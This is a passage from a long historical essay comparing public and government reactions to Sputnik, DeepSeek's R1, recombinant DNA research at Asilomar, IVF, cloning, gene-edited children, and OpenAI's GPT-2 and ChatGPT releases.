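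Surveys taken at the time do not support Launius's claim that only the word "hysteria" begins to capture the American mood. Donald Michael, a social psychologist, reviewed them a year later at a seminar recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (1958), by the International Affairs Seminars of Washington. In one national firm's poll, 13% said that the United States had fallen behind dangerously, 36% that it was behind but would catch up, and 46% that it was at least level with Russia. Only half of the people Gallup polled in Washington and Chicago thought that Sputnik was a blow to American prestige. Sixty percent expected the next great scientific advance to be American. In Minnesota, 65% thought that the country could put up its own satellite within 30 days of the Soviet one, though it took almost four months.

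Some of this calm came from ignorance. In Baltimore, only about 17% of people had a realistic idea of what a satellite was, and the many newspaper articles after the launch hardly changed that. When a reporter went to Sheboygan, Wisconsin, people mostly responded with a grin and a joke. Michael concluded that any trauma had occurred in Washington, where politicians mistook the headlines for public opinion.

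Later polls were gloomier. American Heritage reports that Gallup soon found that half of Americans thought the Soviets were ahead in missiles and long-range rockets. Early in 1958, over a third believed that Soviet rockets "could wipe out most cities in the United States" within hours. Eisenhower's popularity fell from almost 80% to 50% in a year, though a recession and the fight over school segregation in Little Rock presumably contributed. By then the Soviets had orbited a dog, newspapers had printed a leaked government report predicting a Soviet missile advantage, and a Vanguard rocket had risen about four feet on live television and exploded. The later polls asked about missiles, so they are not quite comparable to the earlier ones. Still, the order of events suggests that politicians and journalists became frightened first and much of the public followed.

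### New agencies and an imaginary gap

The alarm over Sputnik led the US government to create new institutions within a year. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA, to pursue advanced military technology. In the 1960s the agency paid for the computer network from which the internet grew. Eisenhower resisted creating a space agency until February, then asked his science adviser for a plan, and NASA opened on 1 October 1958. That September, Congress had passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for school laboratories and textbooks and lent money to college students. Most of these measures would have been worthwhile even without Sputnik.

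The belief in a "missile gap" did more harm. The rocket that carried Sputnik was also an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and Americans reasonably inferred that the Soviets would soon have many of them. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* compares the forecasts with what happened. In late 1957 the CIA projected 100 Soviet ICBMs by 1960, and Air Force intelligence projected 500. By the end of 1960 the Soviets had deployed two. The United States had its first operational ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviets, and never had fewer ICBMs than they did.

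The forecasts were so wrong partly because they counted the missiles that the Soviets could build if they tried. The Defense Department did not begin telling Congress how many they probably would build until January 1960. High numbers also suited the Air Force, which wanted bombers and missiles, and John F. Kennedy, who was running for president in 1960 and wanted an issue. They suited Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, too. He boasted that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power.

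In September 1961 the *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961) reported that new information had led to a "sharp downward revision". The American build-up still continued under Kennedy, who was by then president, and the Minuteman force reached 1,000 missiles in 1967. On a White House recording quoted in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, calls the gap a myth that did great harm.

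### Ten years to a treaty

The U.S. Department of State's *Sputnik, 1957* says that the launch intensified the arms race and that talk of a nuclear test ban faded for several years. The second claim goes too far, because test-ban negotiations opened in Geneva in October 1958, and the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then stopped testing until 1961. But an agreement about space itself took ten years.

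In August 1957, before Sputnik, Western governments proposed inspecting space launches, but the Soviets rejected the proposal. For the next few years the Soviets would discuss a ban on weapons in space only if the Americans also gave up their missile bases abroad. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, they dropped this condition after the August 1963 treaty limiting nuclear tests. In October the UN General Assembly unanimously called on states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The Outer Space Treaty of January 1967 made this binding. It bans nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, reserves the Moon for peaceful purposes, and bars any country from claiming territory in space.

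The danger that a nuclear weapon in space posed to everyone's satellites, including those of the country that used it, helped bring the two sides together. In July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion damaged or destroyed eight of the 24 satellites then in orbit, as Porteous (2025) reports in *Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty*.

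The other obstacle was inspection, on which the Baruch Plan had failed. Kennedy's advisers unanimously opposed a ban, partly because the United States could not detect a warhead in orbit and partly because foreign inspectors might learn about its spy satellites. Kennedy overruled them and asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection in every case. In September 1963 an American official, Raymond Garthoff, privately told a Soviet diplomat that it would not insist. The diplomat said that his government had been "very wary" of inspectors, and the Soviet foreign minister soon publicly proposed a ban. American tracking stations could detect launches and objects in orbit but not what the objects carried, and Kennedy considered that enough.

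It was enough because neither side was giving up much. A missile on the ground was a cheaper and better way to hit a city than a bomb in orbit. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, reports that many scholars doubt anyone would have signed if orbital weapons had been practical. The historian Walter McDougall said that as a way to keep weapons out of space, the treaty was "all show and no substance." The book gives more credit to the lawyers who had been drafting rules for space since before Sputnik, and to developing countries, which pressed for broader rules. It also notes that two days before signing, the Soviets tested a weapon designed to carry a warhead part of the way around the Earth.

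McDougall is probably right about why agreement was possible, but an easy agreement can still be useful. No state is known to have put a nuclear weapon in orbit, and when the United States said in 2024 that Russia was developing one to destroy satellites, President Putin denied it instead of defending the idea.

### DeepSeek's R1 and the $5.6 million figure

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund in Hangzhou run by Liang Wenfeng. R1 is a reasoning model, trained to work through a problem at length before it answers. It roughly matched o1, a reasoning model the American company OpenAI had previewed four months earlier, on several tests of mathematics and programming. DeepSeek published R1's weights, which are the files needed to run it, along with a paper explaining the training method.

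Most of the excitement was about money. Newspapers reported that DeepSeek had trained its model for under $6 million, while American companies were spending billions. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the earlier model on which R1 was built. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The report stated plainly that this covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also left out salaries and the price of buying the chips. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware. In *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, which again covered only chip time.

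DeepSeek's cost figure for V3 was accurate but covered less than most readers thought. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in late January 2025 that V3 was roughly what he would have expected from the industry's trend of falling costs. He was a competitor and was arguing for tighter export controls in the same essay, but his explanation fits the figures better than a hundredfold breakthrough does.

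On Monday 27 January, Nvidia, whose chips most AI companies use, lost 17% of its value. The loss of about $590 billion was the largest any company had suffered in a day. Investors feared that cheap training would mean fewer chip sales. Yet DeepSeek had released R1 a week earlier and the cost figure a month earlier. The news that weekend was that DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, and that the investor Marc Andreessen had called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment". The app ranking showed everyone how much attention DeepSeek was getting, which the technical report had not done. The investors' fear turned out to be wrong, at least for Nvidia, which became the first company worth $4 trillion less than six months later.

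### Bans, downloads and policy

Governments began restricting the DeepSeek app within days. Italy's data protection authority blocked it on 30 January. Taiwan barred its public agencies from using it, and Australia ordered it removed from all government devices on 4 February. Several South Korean ministries blocked it, and the country's privacy regulator stopped new downloads for about two months. Texas and New York banned it from state devices, and NASA and the US Navy told staff not to use it.

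Officials objected mainly that the app stored its users' data in China, where the state could demand access. That is a much smaller worry than a powerful AI in a rival's hands, and it did not apply to the model itself, R1, which Microsoft and Amazon were both offering on their own servers by the end of January. Meanwhile, millions of people had downloaded the app. Many were surely just curious, so downloads are a poor measure of trust, but they show that large numbers of people can start using a technology in the same week that a government warns against it.

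President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, but R1 explains only part of what followed. The United States had restricted chip sales to China since October 2022, and OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a $500 billion plan for data centres, the day after R1's release, too soon to be a response. In April 2025 the government restricted exports of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market, but it reversed that decision in July, and in December Trump said he would allow sales of a stronger chip. His AI plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, also urged American developers to release more open models. DeepSeek's success had made that argument easier to make, because companies and governments abroad could now build on Chinese models.

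In China, Liang met the premier, Li Qiang, on the day R1 came out, and in February he attended a meeting of business leaders with President Xi Jinping. City governments and hospitals rushed to install the model. In April Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that China should become self-reliant in AI, including in advanced chips. In July, three days after Trump published his plan, Li proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. China was thus both competing and offering to cooperate well before its talks with the United States in 2026.

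As of late 2026, Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, and these are some months behind the best American models. In July 2026 Semafor reported that another strong Chinese release had sharpened American worries, and that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had asked Washington to restrict the use of powerful new Chinese models in the United States. Both companies sell competing products, so the restrictions they sought on security grounds would also help their business. European officials feared depending on either country.

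### Who was surprised, and did the comparison matter?

In both cases, specialists had the least reason to be surprised. DeepSeek had started a price war in China in May 2024 and released a preview of R1 that November. Politicians and journalists reacted most strongly in 1957, and investors did in 2025. Public fear did not force the government to act in either case. Americans were mostly unconcerned about Sputnik at first, and many installed DeepSeek on their phones.

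The two disclosures differed in how easily outsiders could check them. The Soviets kept their rocket secret, so belief in a missile gap could last for almost four years on the basis of guesses. Anyone with enough computing power could test R1 on the day it appeared, and researchers were soon reproducing parts of its training. American companies could use whatever they learned from it. This openness probably helps explain why exaggerated claims about DeepSeek faded within months. R1 also did not lead the United States to create a new agency on the scale of NASA.

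Decent evidence suggests that the American reaction to Sputnik made the rivalry worse. The U.S. Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957), written within two weeks of the launch, concluded that near-hysteria in the United States was increasing concern in friendly countries. The agency's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) found that people abroad by then almost automatically treated space news as part of a race. Soviet leaders themselves showed little enthusiasm at first, according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007). *Pravda*, the party newspaper, gave the launch a short, dry report and ran a banner headline only the next day, after seeing the foreign coverage.

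The evidence that calling R1 a "Sputnik moment" had a similar effect is weaker. The phrase was already overused. President Obama had used it in 2011 to argue for research spending, and the investor Kai-Fu Lee had used it to describe the Chinese reaction when a Google program beat the world's best Go players. The chip controls were also more than two years old. The phrase did suggest a response, because people remember Sputnik as leading to more spending and the Moon landing. Someone who remembered the missile gap might have asked first whether the rival was really ahead. I can only guess that the label made it a little easier to win support for an existing rivalry.

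### The dispute over "arms race"

Many researchers object to calling AI competition an arms race. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, argued in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) that the term means rivals building up their armed forces against each other unusually fast, and that military spending on AI was too small to qualify. AI is also a general technology, more like electricity than a missile. Most of it goes into commercial products, and one country's better medical software does not make its neighbour less safe. DeepSeek's publication of its model's design supports this objection, since no government in an arms race would let its engineers do that.

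Scharre still saw a risk in the competition, and described a security dilemma in which armies, afraid of falling behind, put AI into use before testing it properly. His argument about spending is weaker now, because models that find flaws in software have obvious military uses whoever pays for them.

Katja Grace, who disputed the fire-alarm argument, also criticizes the logic of the arms-race label in *AI Is Not an Arms Race* (2023), an essay in *Time*. In a simple arms race, each side is better off building arms, whatever the other does. She compares AI instead to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by walking carefully, but if one person sprints, the ice may break under all of them. If the comparison holds, running faster because a rival is running is a mistake even for a selfish person. People who think advanced AI poses little danger, or that a cautious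 leader could use its lead to make AI safe, still have a reason to race.

Another objection is that talking about a race can start one. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the language of a race could encourage governments to cut corners on safety and see each other as enemies, even if nobody was yet racing. In 2025 Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that there was little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first. Liang has said openly that DeepSeek's goal is AGI, which complicates this argument, though his goal is a company's ambition rather than a national programme. The missile gap shows the risk of a government confusing what a rival could build with what it is building.

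## Gene splicing, test-tube babies, cloning and gene-edited children

Between 1974 and 2018 biologists disclosed four abilities that alarmed many people: splicing genes from one species into another, conceiving a baby outside the body, cloning a mammal from an adult's cell, and editing the genes of children before birth. None of them started an open race between states, as the atomic bomb and Sputnik had. Gene splicing and conception outside the body became ordinary parts of medicine, while many countries ban cloning people or editing human genes in ways that children would inherit.

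### The scientists who paused their own work

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, was preparing to put DNA from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. One of Berg's students described the plan on a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, and Robert Pollack, a microbiologist there, telephoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and put off inserting the DNA into the bacterium. Pollack later called the state of such research a "pre-Hiroshima condition", according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991) by Donald Fredrickson, who ran the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) during most of the controversy that followed.

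By 1973 two other Californians, Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, had a method for splicing almost any DNA. They used an enzyme that cuts DNA and leaves "sticky" ends, which join to any other DNA cut by the same enzyme. When Boyer described the method at a conference that June, the scientists there voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the dangers, and the Academy turned to Berg.

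In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Boyer and Cohen, published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria, which might spread cancer. The signers admitted they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

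The people who stood to gain most from the technology disclosed its hazards themselves. Time's *Doomsday* found no similar self-policing since 1939, when a few physicists asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data that might help Germany. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, many biologists protested the pause, but all of them observed it.

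### Asilomar and the matching of barriers to risks

The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast, to decide how to end it. Berg chose the guests, who were mostly molecular biologists. Sixteen journalists promised to publish nothing until the meeting was over.

The scientists argued for three days. James Watson, who had helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed Berg's letter, now wanted to end the pause without detailed rules. On the third evening, a panel of lawyers described how a court might hold a laboratory liable for an accident. One of them, Alexander Capron, recalled the warning that less well-informed people would step in if scientists did not take the lead (Michigan Public, 2025). Fredrickson thinks this made the scientists more determined to agree on something. The next day, only four or five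 people voted against the organisers' statement.

The published version, *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975), was practical because scientists could follow it without knowing how dangerous the work was. They would estimate the risk of an experiment and use barriers to match.

| Estimated risk | Typical experiment | Barriers |
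|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Joining DNA from bacteria that already swap genes in nature | Ordinary clinical-laboratory practice: lab coats, no eating, prompt disinfection |
| Low | Joining DNA from bacteria that do not normally swap genes | Entry for staff only, no sucking liquids into tubes by mouth, safety cabinets for work that makes a mist |
| Moderate | Putting DNA from animal viruses or mammals into bacteria | Gloves, air pressure that draws air inwards, and weakened bacteria |
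| High | Making an organism that could cause severe disease or ecological damage | Airlocks, showers on leaving, treatment of all waste, and bacteria that tests show cannot grow outside |
| Too high for now | Copying DNA from the most dangerous germs, or genes for toxins | None adequate, so scientists should wait |

The weakened bacteria were the cleverest safeguard. Walls and gloves fail when people are careless, but a bacterium that cannot live outside the laboratory is much less dangerous if it escapes. Sydney Brenner, a biologist from Cambridge, England, championed the idea at the meeting, and one group worked late into the night and had a design for a safer virus by morning. The rules were meant to start strict and loosen with experience. For example, experiments with a purified piece of virus DNA that did not cause tumours needed a moderate-risk laboratory at first, but could move to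 a low-risk one once safer bacteria were available.

NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines in June 1976, with four levels of physical containment, P1 to P4. NIH could enforce the guidelines because it funded much of the research. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) reports that companies followed them voluntarily, although they did not depend on NIH money. Within a few years, members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research, but none passed.

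NIH began to relax the rules substantially at the end of 1978, after specialists had concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to become a dangerous germ. Imperiale and Casadevall think the fears at Asilomar were greatly overstated. They are probably right, but nobody could have known that in 1974, and the scientists gave up little by waiting.

### The Cambridge hearings

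Most of the people who lived near the laboratories had no say at Asilomar. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, told the meeting in an open letter that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate the field alone. Brenner said most people read the letter and threw it away (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

The group had more success in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory. Several Harvard biologists objected, and a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) recounts that the article reached Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who had once proposed paving over Harvard Yard for parking. At public hearings in the summer of 1976, Vellucci warned of "something that could crawl out of the laboratory, such as a Frankenstein". He also asked,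 more sensibly, why anyone would do this work in one of the most crowded cities in the country.

In July the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month "good faith" moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. It later extended the pause and appointed a panel of residents to study the question. Cambridge Day, a local newspaper, lists a nun who worked as a nurse, a clerk at a typewriter-ribbon company and a physician among the members. The panel met twice a week for four months and heard both sides, as a jury would.

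In January 1977 the panel recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines, with extra precautions such as health checks for laboratory workers. In February the council rejected Vellucci's proposed complete ban and made the panel's recommendations law, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. P4 work stayed illegal, and David Baltimore, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had helped organise Asilomar, complained that the city forbade experiments that NIH allowed.

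Robert Neer, a resident who later helped write the city's rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that the scientists' own pause had frightened people, who took it as an admission that the work was dangerous. Yet after months of evidence, a panel of laypeople reached nearly the same conclusion as the experts. This was a single panel in a university city, so it shows only that such agreement is possible.

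The question came up again in 1980 over commercial laboratories. When the Genetics Institute, a new company, wanted to open a laboratory in neighbouring Somerville, its founder said he would willingly swallow anything he made there. About 200 residents came to discuss the plan and were not convinced. The company moved first to Boston and then to Cambridge. Biogen, another new company, had already chosen Cambridge, partly because the rules there were strict but settled. When it asked to expand in 1982, no residents came to object.

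That October the US government approved human insulin made by genetically engineered bacteria, the first drug of its kind. Until then, diabetics had relied on insulin from pigs and cattle. The public could now see what gene splicing was for, but according to Scheffler, the city's politicians came to support it mainly for the jobs and tax revenue. Vellucci privately told the head of the Genetics Institute, "I'm going to roast you", but assured him that he wanted the company in Cambridge. The city now has about 130 biotechnology companies with permits for gene-splicing research.

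### Louise Brown

On 25 July 1978, in Oldham, England, Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In IVF, doctors fertilise an egg in a laboratory and place the embryo in the womb. The physiologist Robert Edwards, the surgeon Patrick Steptoe and the nurse and embryologist Jean Purdy had worked on the technique for about a decade. Britain's Medical Research Council had refused to fund them in 1971, partly because it doubted that the work was safe.

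At a meeting in Washington that year, Watson told Edwards he would have to accept infanticide, because there would be mistakes. The American bioethicist Leon Kass argued that nobody had the right to expose a future child to an unknown risk of deformity. His objection was serious, because the child could not consent and no animal test could have completely settled the question of risk. Edwards and Steptoe went ahead with private money.

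Louise was born healthy, contrary to the most frightening prediction. In a 1969 Harris poll, most Americans had said that test-tube babies were against God's will. But weeks after the birth, Gallup found that about 60% approved of IVF, and more than half said they would consider it if they could not have children otherwise. Cardinal Albino Luciani, who became Pope John Paul I that August, sent the baby his good wishes, although the Catholic Church opposed IVF and still does.

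A second IVF baby, born in India ten weeks later, had a very different reception. A committee appointed by the state government rejected her doctor Subhash Mukherjee's claim that she was conceived through IVF, and he killed himself in 1981. Indian scientists recognised his work only decades later.

Governments took longer to respond than the public. Britain appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock in 1982, and in 1990 Parliament set up a licensing authority and forbade scientists to keep embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The United States never created a similar authority, and federal funding for IVF research was blocked after an ethics board lapsed in 1980, so private clinics developed the treatment with little supervision. In a 2013 Pew survey, only 12% of Americans said IVF was morally wrong. More than ten million people have now been born through IVF.

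### Dolly

Dolly the sheep was more than seven months old when the public learned of her. Ian Wilmut, Keith Campbell and their colleagues at the Roslin Institute near Edinburgh had taken the nucleus, which holds most of a cell's DNA, from an adult sheep's udder cell and put it into an egg whose own nucleus they had removed. They tried this 277 times and got one lamb. *Nature* was due to publish the result on 27 February 1997, but the *Observer*, a British newspaper, broke the story on the 23rd.

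The cloning of a sheep immediately led to public discussion about cloning people. On Monday President Clinton asked his bioethics commission to report within 90 days, and on 4 March he barred federal money for cloning humans. Polls taken within about a week found that close to nine in ten Americans objected to human cloning. In June the commission said that trying to clone a child would be wrong for the time being because it was unsafe.

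Within a year, in January 1998, 19 European countries signed a binding Council of Europe protocol banning the cloning of human beings. It came into force in 2001. Britain and Germany did not sign, though both had their own laws. Many other countries passed national bans.

At the United Nations, nearly every government agreed that nobody should clone a baby. In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty to ban it. The United States, Costa Rica and others would only accept a treaty that also banned cloning embryos for medical research. Britain, China and other countries with research programmes refused to give up that research. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80–79 to postpone the matter. In March 2005 the General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, to adopt a non-binding declaration against all human cloning "incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life".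 The same dispute stopped the US Congress from passing a ban, and the United States still has no federal law against cloning a person.

Nobody is known to have cloned a child, even where it is legal. The bans are probably only part of the reason. Cloning mammals produces many failed pregnancies and sick newborns, and few people want a cloned child when IVF can give most of them an ordinary one. Countries gave up little by banning the cloning of children, and they began to disagree as soon as a ban would have made one of them give up a line of medical research.

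### He Jiankui

In 2012 scientists disclosed that they could turn CRISPR, a system bacteria use against viruses, into a cheap tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. *Trust in Science* describes how the debate then followed the pattern of the 1970s: informal talks among scientists, a published call to ban some uses, and a conference. Baltimore chaired the conference in Washington in December 2015. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to make gene-edited children until the method was safe and society broadly agreed.

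He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, went ahead anyway and edited embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The fathers had HIV, but clinics could already prevent infection by washing the sperm, so the children gained very little and were exposed to unknown risks. He had hired an American publicist and planned his announcement around a second conference in Hong Kong. But *MIT Technology Review* found his trial in a public registry and reported it first, on 25 November 2018. He Jiankui then announced the birth of twin girls on YouTube.

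The website of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, published an article praising the achievement, then soon deleted it. Within a day, 122 Chinese scientists had signed a letter calling the experiment crazy. Three days after the news broke, He Jiankui presented his data at a conference in Hong Kong, and other scientists saw that the edits did not match the natural mutation he had meant to copy. Baltimore, who also chaired this conference, called the episode a failure of self-regulation by scientists. Several American researchers had known of the plan beforehand, but none had stopped it or warned the public.

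In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally and fined him three million yuan. The authorities confirmed that a third gene-edited child had been born. In 2021 China made implanting a gene-edited or cloned human embryo a crime punishable by up to seven years in prison. The government thus treated the first gene-edited births as a scandal, although it could have claimed them as a Chinese lead in a new technology.

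In March 2019, 18 scientists and ethicists, including Berg, called for a worldwide moratorium on making gene-edited children. The World Health Organization set up a registry of gene-editing research and in 2021 published recommendations on how countries should oversee it, but did not propose a treaty. No scientist has publicly repeated the experiment, though by late 2025 American start-ups were raising money to study embryo editing.

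### The weapons programme that Asilomar missed

*Taking responsibility* (Hurlbut, 2025) calls Asilomar's reputation as a model of self-regulation "near-mythic". The meeting's most serious omission was weapons. Baltimore told the opening session that gene splicing was possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare, and that the meeting was not designed to deal with it. One working group wanted a treaty against altering microbes for any military purpose, but the organisers left this proposal out of their statement. Cobb quotes Baltimore's explanation that some participants regarded the matter as a question of free inquiry.

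Baltimore later said that he and others had believed, "somewhat naively", that everyone would keep the Biological Weapons Convention, according to *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War* (Jacobsen, 2026). Governments signed the treaty in 1972, and it came into force a month after Asilomar. President Nixon had already ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. Leitenberg (2014) told the US Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain's draft treaty banned research and provided for on-site verification, but that American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions.

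At the end of 1971, a few months before signing the Biological Weapons Convention, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually had 40 to 50 research, testing and production sites, and some of the factories were ready to make thousands of tons of germs within a year if war seemed likely. Scientists used genetic engineering to try to create strains that could defeat antibiotics and vaccines. They achieved less than the programme's scale suggests, since the weapons in storage in 1990 still contained unmodified strains.

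Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, thinks that scientific ambition was one cause of the Soviet programme. Soviet biology was far behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the military that genetic engineering would make better weapons, which also brought the new science into the country. The secret police told weapons scientists that the Americans were still running a programme, so the Soviet Union was caught in a security dilemma with a rival that had already stopped. An American double agent had also told Moscow the same false story for a time, though Leitenberg concludes from his interviews that this did not affect the decision.

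Two of the Soviet delegates at Asilomar worked at the institute Ovchinnikov directed. Before everyone left, a Soviet spokesman said that a politically divided world could still have an undivided scientific community. It is unclear how much the delegates knew about the weapons programme. A senior Soviet weapons scientist defected to Britain in 1989, but President Gorbachev kept denying that the programme existed, and Russia admitted it only in 1992.

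Berg's letter did not cause the programme, which had already begun, and a sentence about weapons in the Asilomar statement would hardly have ended it. But the scientists' restraint depended on conferences, published papers and public grants, none of which reached a secret military laboratory. The organisers of the 2025 anniversary meeting put biological weapons and AI on the agenda, according to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*.

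### Why there was no open race, and how AI compares

Low military value explains much of the calm response to these techniques. A cloned soldier would take about eighteen years to grow up, so the cloning of Dolly the sheep gave armies no reason to worry. Gene splicing was the one technique with an obvious military use, and the Soviet Union pursued it. The United States did not respond in kind, because it considered germs poor weapons and did not know the size of the Soviet effort. AI is different because a model that finds flaws in software is useful to any army or spy agency, and other governments know it.

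It also helped that few laboratories could splice genes in 1974. The leading scientists knew one another, and Berg could fit many of them into one conference centre. By 2018 CRISPR was cheap and many laboratories could use it, so one determined scientist was enough to break the agreement. AI is somewhere in between. Only a few companies can afford to train a frontier model, so an agreement among them is conceivable. But anyone can copy a model once its files are public, as happened with DeepSeek's R1.

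Visible benefits did more to win acceptance than to prevent a race. IVF gave couples children and gene splicing gave diabetics insulin, while human cloning and He Jiankui's edits offered almost nobody anything they needed. AI clearly has visible benefits too, since millions of people use it every day. That makes acceptance more likely, but it also means people would give up more in a pause than they did in 1974, when gene splicing had no products yet.

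Biologists' ability to police themselves depended heavily on research funding. NIH could cut off funding to a scientist who ignored its rules, and most of the biologists who paused their work lost a few months of research rather than a business. AI developers have also called for restraint, most notably in 2026, but they answer to investors, and no single funder can discipline them all. Even in biology, self-policing failed to stop He Jiankui, and it took a criminal court to punish him. AI shares biology's visible benefits and, for now, its small number of leading laboratories, but it lacks the low military value and common funder that probably did more to keep the response to biology calm.

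## ChatGPT and the AI summits, 2022 to 2026

More than three years before ChatGPT, OpenAI tried the biologists' restraint on a small scale. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, which could write several coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it feared malicious uses, so it would publish only a much smaller version as "an experiment in responsible disclosure".

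### GPT-2 and the charge of publicity

OpenAI released larger versions of GPT-2 in May and August 2019 and the full model in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, 2019) explains that the gaps between releases gave the company time to study risks and benefits as the models grew.

Many researchers thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention. Anima Anandkumar, a computer scientist at the California Institute of Technology, accused it of hyping the model, spreading fear and making the work impossible to reproduce. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company because AI researchers could not go on for long without considering how people might misuse what they produced.

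Despite earlier fears of misuse, OpenAI found no malicious uses of the versions it had released, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a newsletter article from that year. OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had reproduced the full model. Two graduate students at Brown University, neither with a background in language models, had also reproduced it by August. When OpenAI published the full model, it admitted that others had released larger ones since the summer. It had kept to its schedule mainly to give later developers a test case.

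Nobody can prove what OpenAI's motives were. The warning brought publicity, but the company also let outsiders study the model and reported that its fears had not come true, steps that a pure publicity stunt would not have required. The more practical problem was that OpenAI acted alone in withholding the model, so in 2019 two students could undo its pause in a few months. Nearly every laboratory that could splice genes had joined the 1974 pause.

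### A billion users

OpenAI released ChatGPT to everyone at once on 30 November 2022 and called it a research preview. Specialists had little reason to be surprised, because developers had been able to pay for similar models for months. But ChatGPT was free and worked like a text conversation, so people with no interest in AI research could try it.

| Date | Weekly ChatGPT users, by OpenAI's count |
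|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| October 2025 | Over 800 million |
| February 2026 | 900 million |
| September 2026 | 1.2 billion |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave the first two figures at a company event that Willison (2025) covered in *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*. CTV News reported the third figure. Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026) reported the last, which equals about one in seven people alive.

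Some institutions that banned ChatGPT soon lifted their bans. New York City's schools blocked it in January 2023 and reversed the decision in May. By then students and teachers were using it anyway, and the schools chancellor said the ban had overlooked the tool's potential.

The growth shows that a great many people find the technology useful enough to keep using but, like the DeepSeek downloads, it is a poor measure of trust. OpenAI counts someone who asks for one recipe a week in the same way as a programmer who uses ChatGPT all day, and some people use it only because their employers or classmates do. Polls in the same years found that Americans were becoming more worried about AI. Couples who used IVF had usually decided that they approved of it, whereas people can use ChatGPT every week without deciding whether companies should build more powerful systems.

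### Italy's ban and Europe's late rules

On 31 March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It said the company had no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, did not check users' ages, and had recently let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI blocked access from Italy, where some people already relied on ChatGPT for work. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered, while more Italians used tools to get round the block.

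The ban lasted four weeks. OpenAI added an age check, a clearer privacy notice and a form for people to object to the use of their data, and the regulator let ChatGPT return. Italy got real concessions quickly, but they concerned privacy and would have been much the same for a weaker chatbot.

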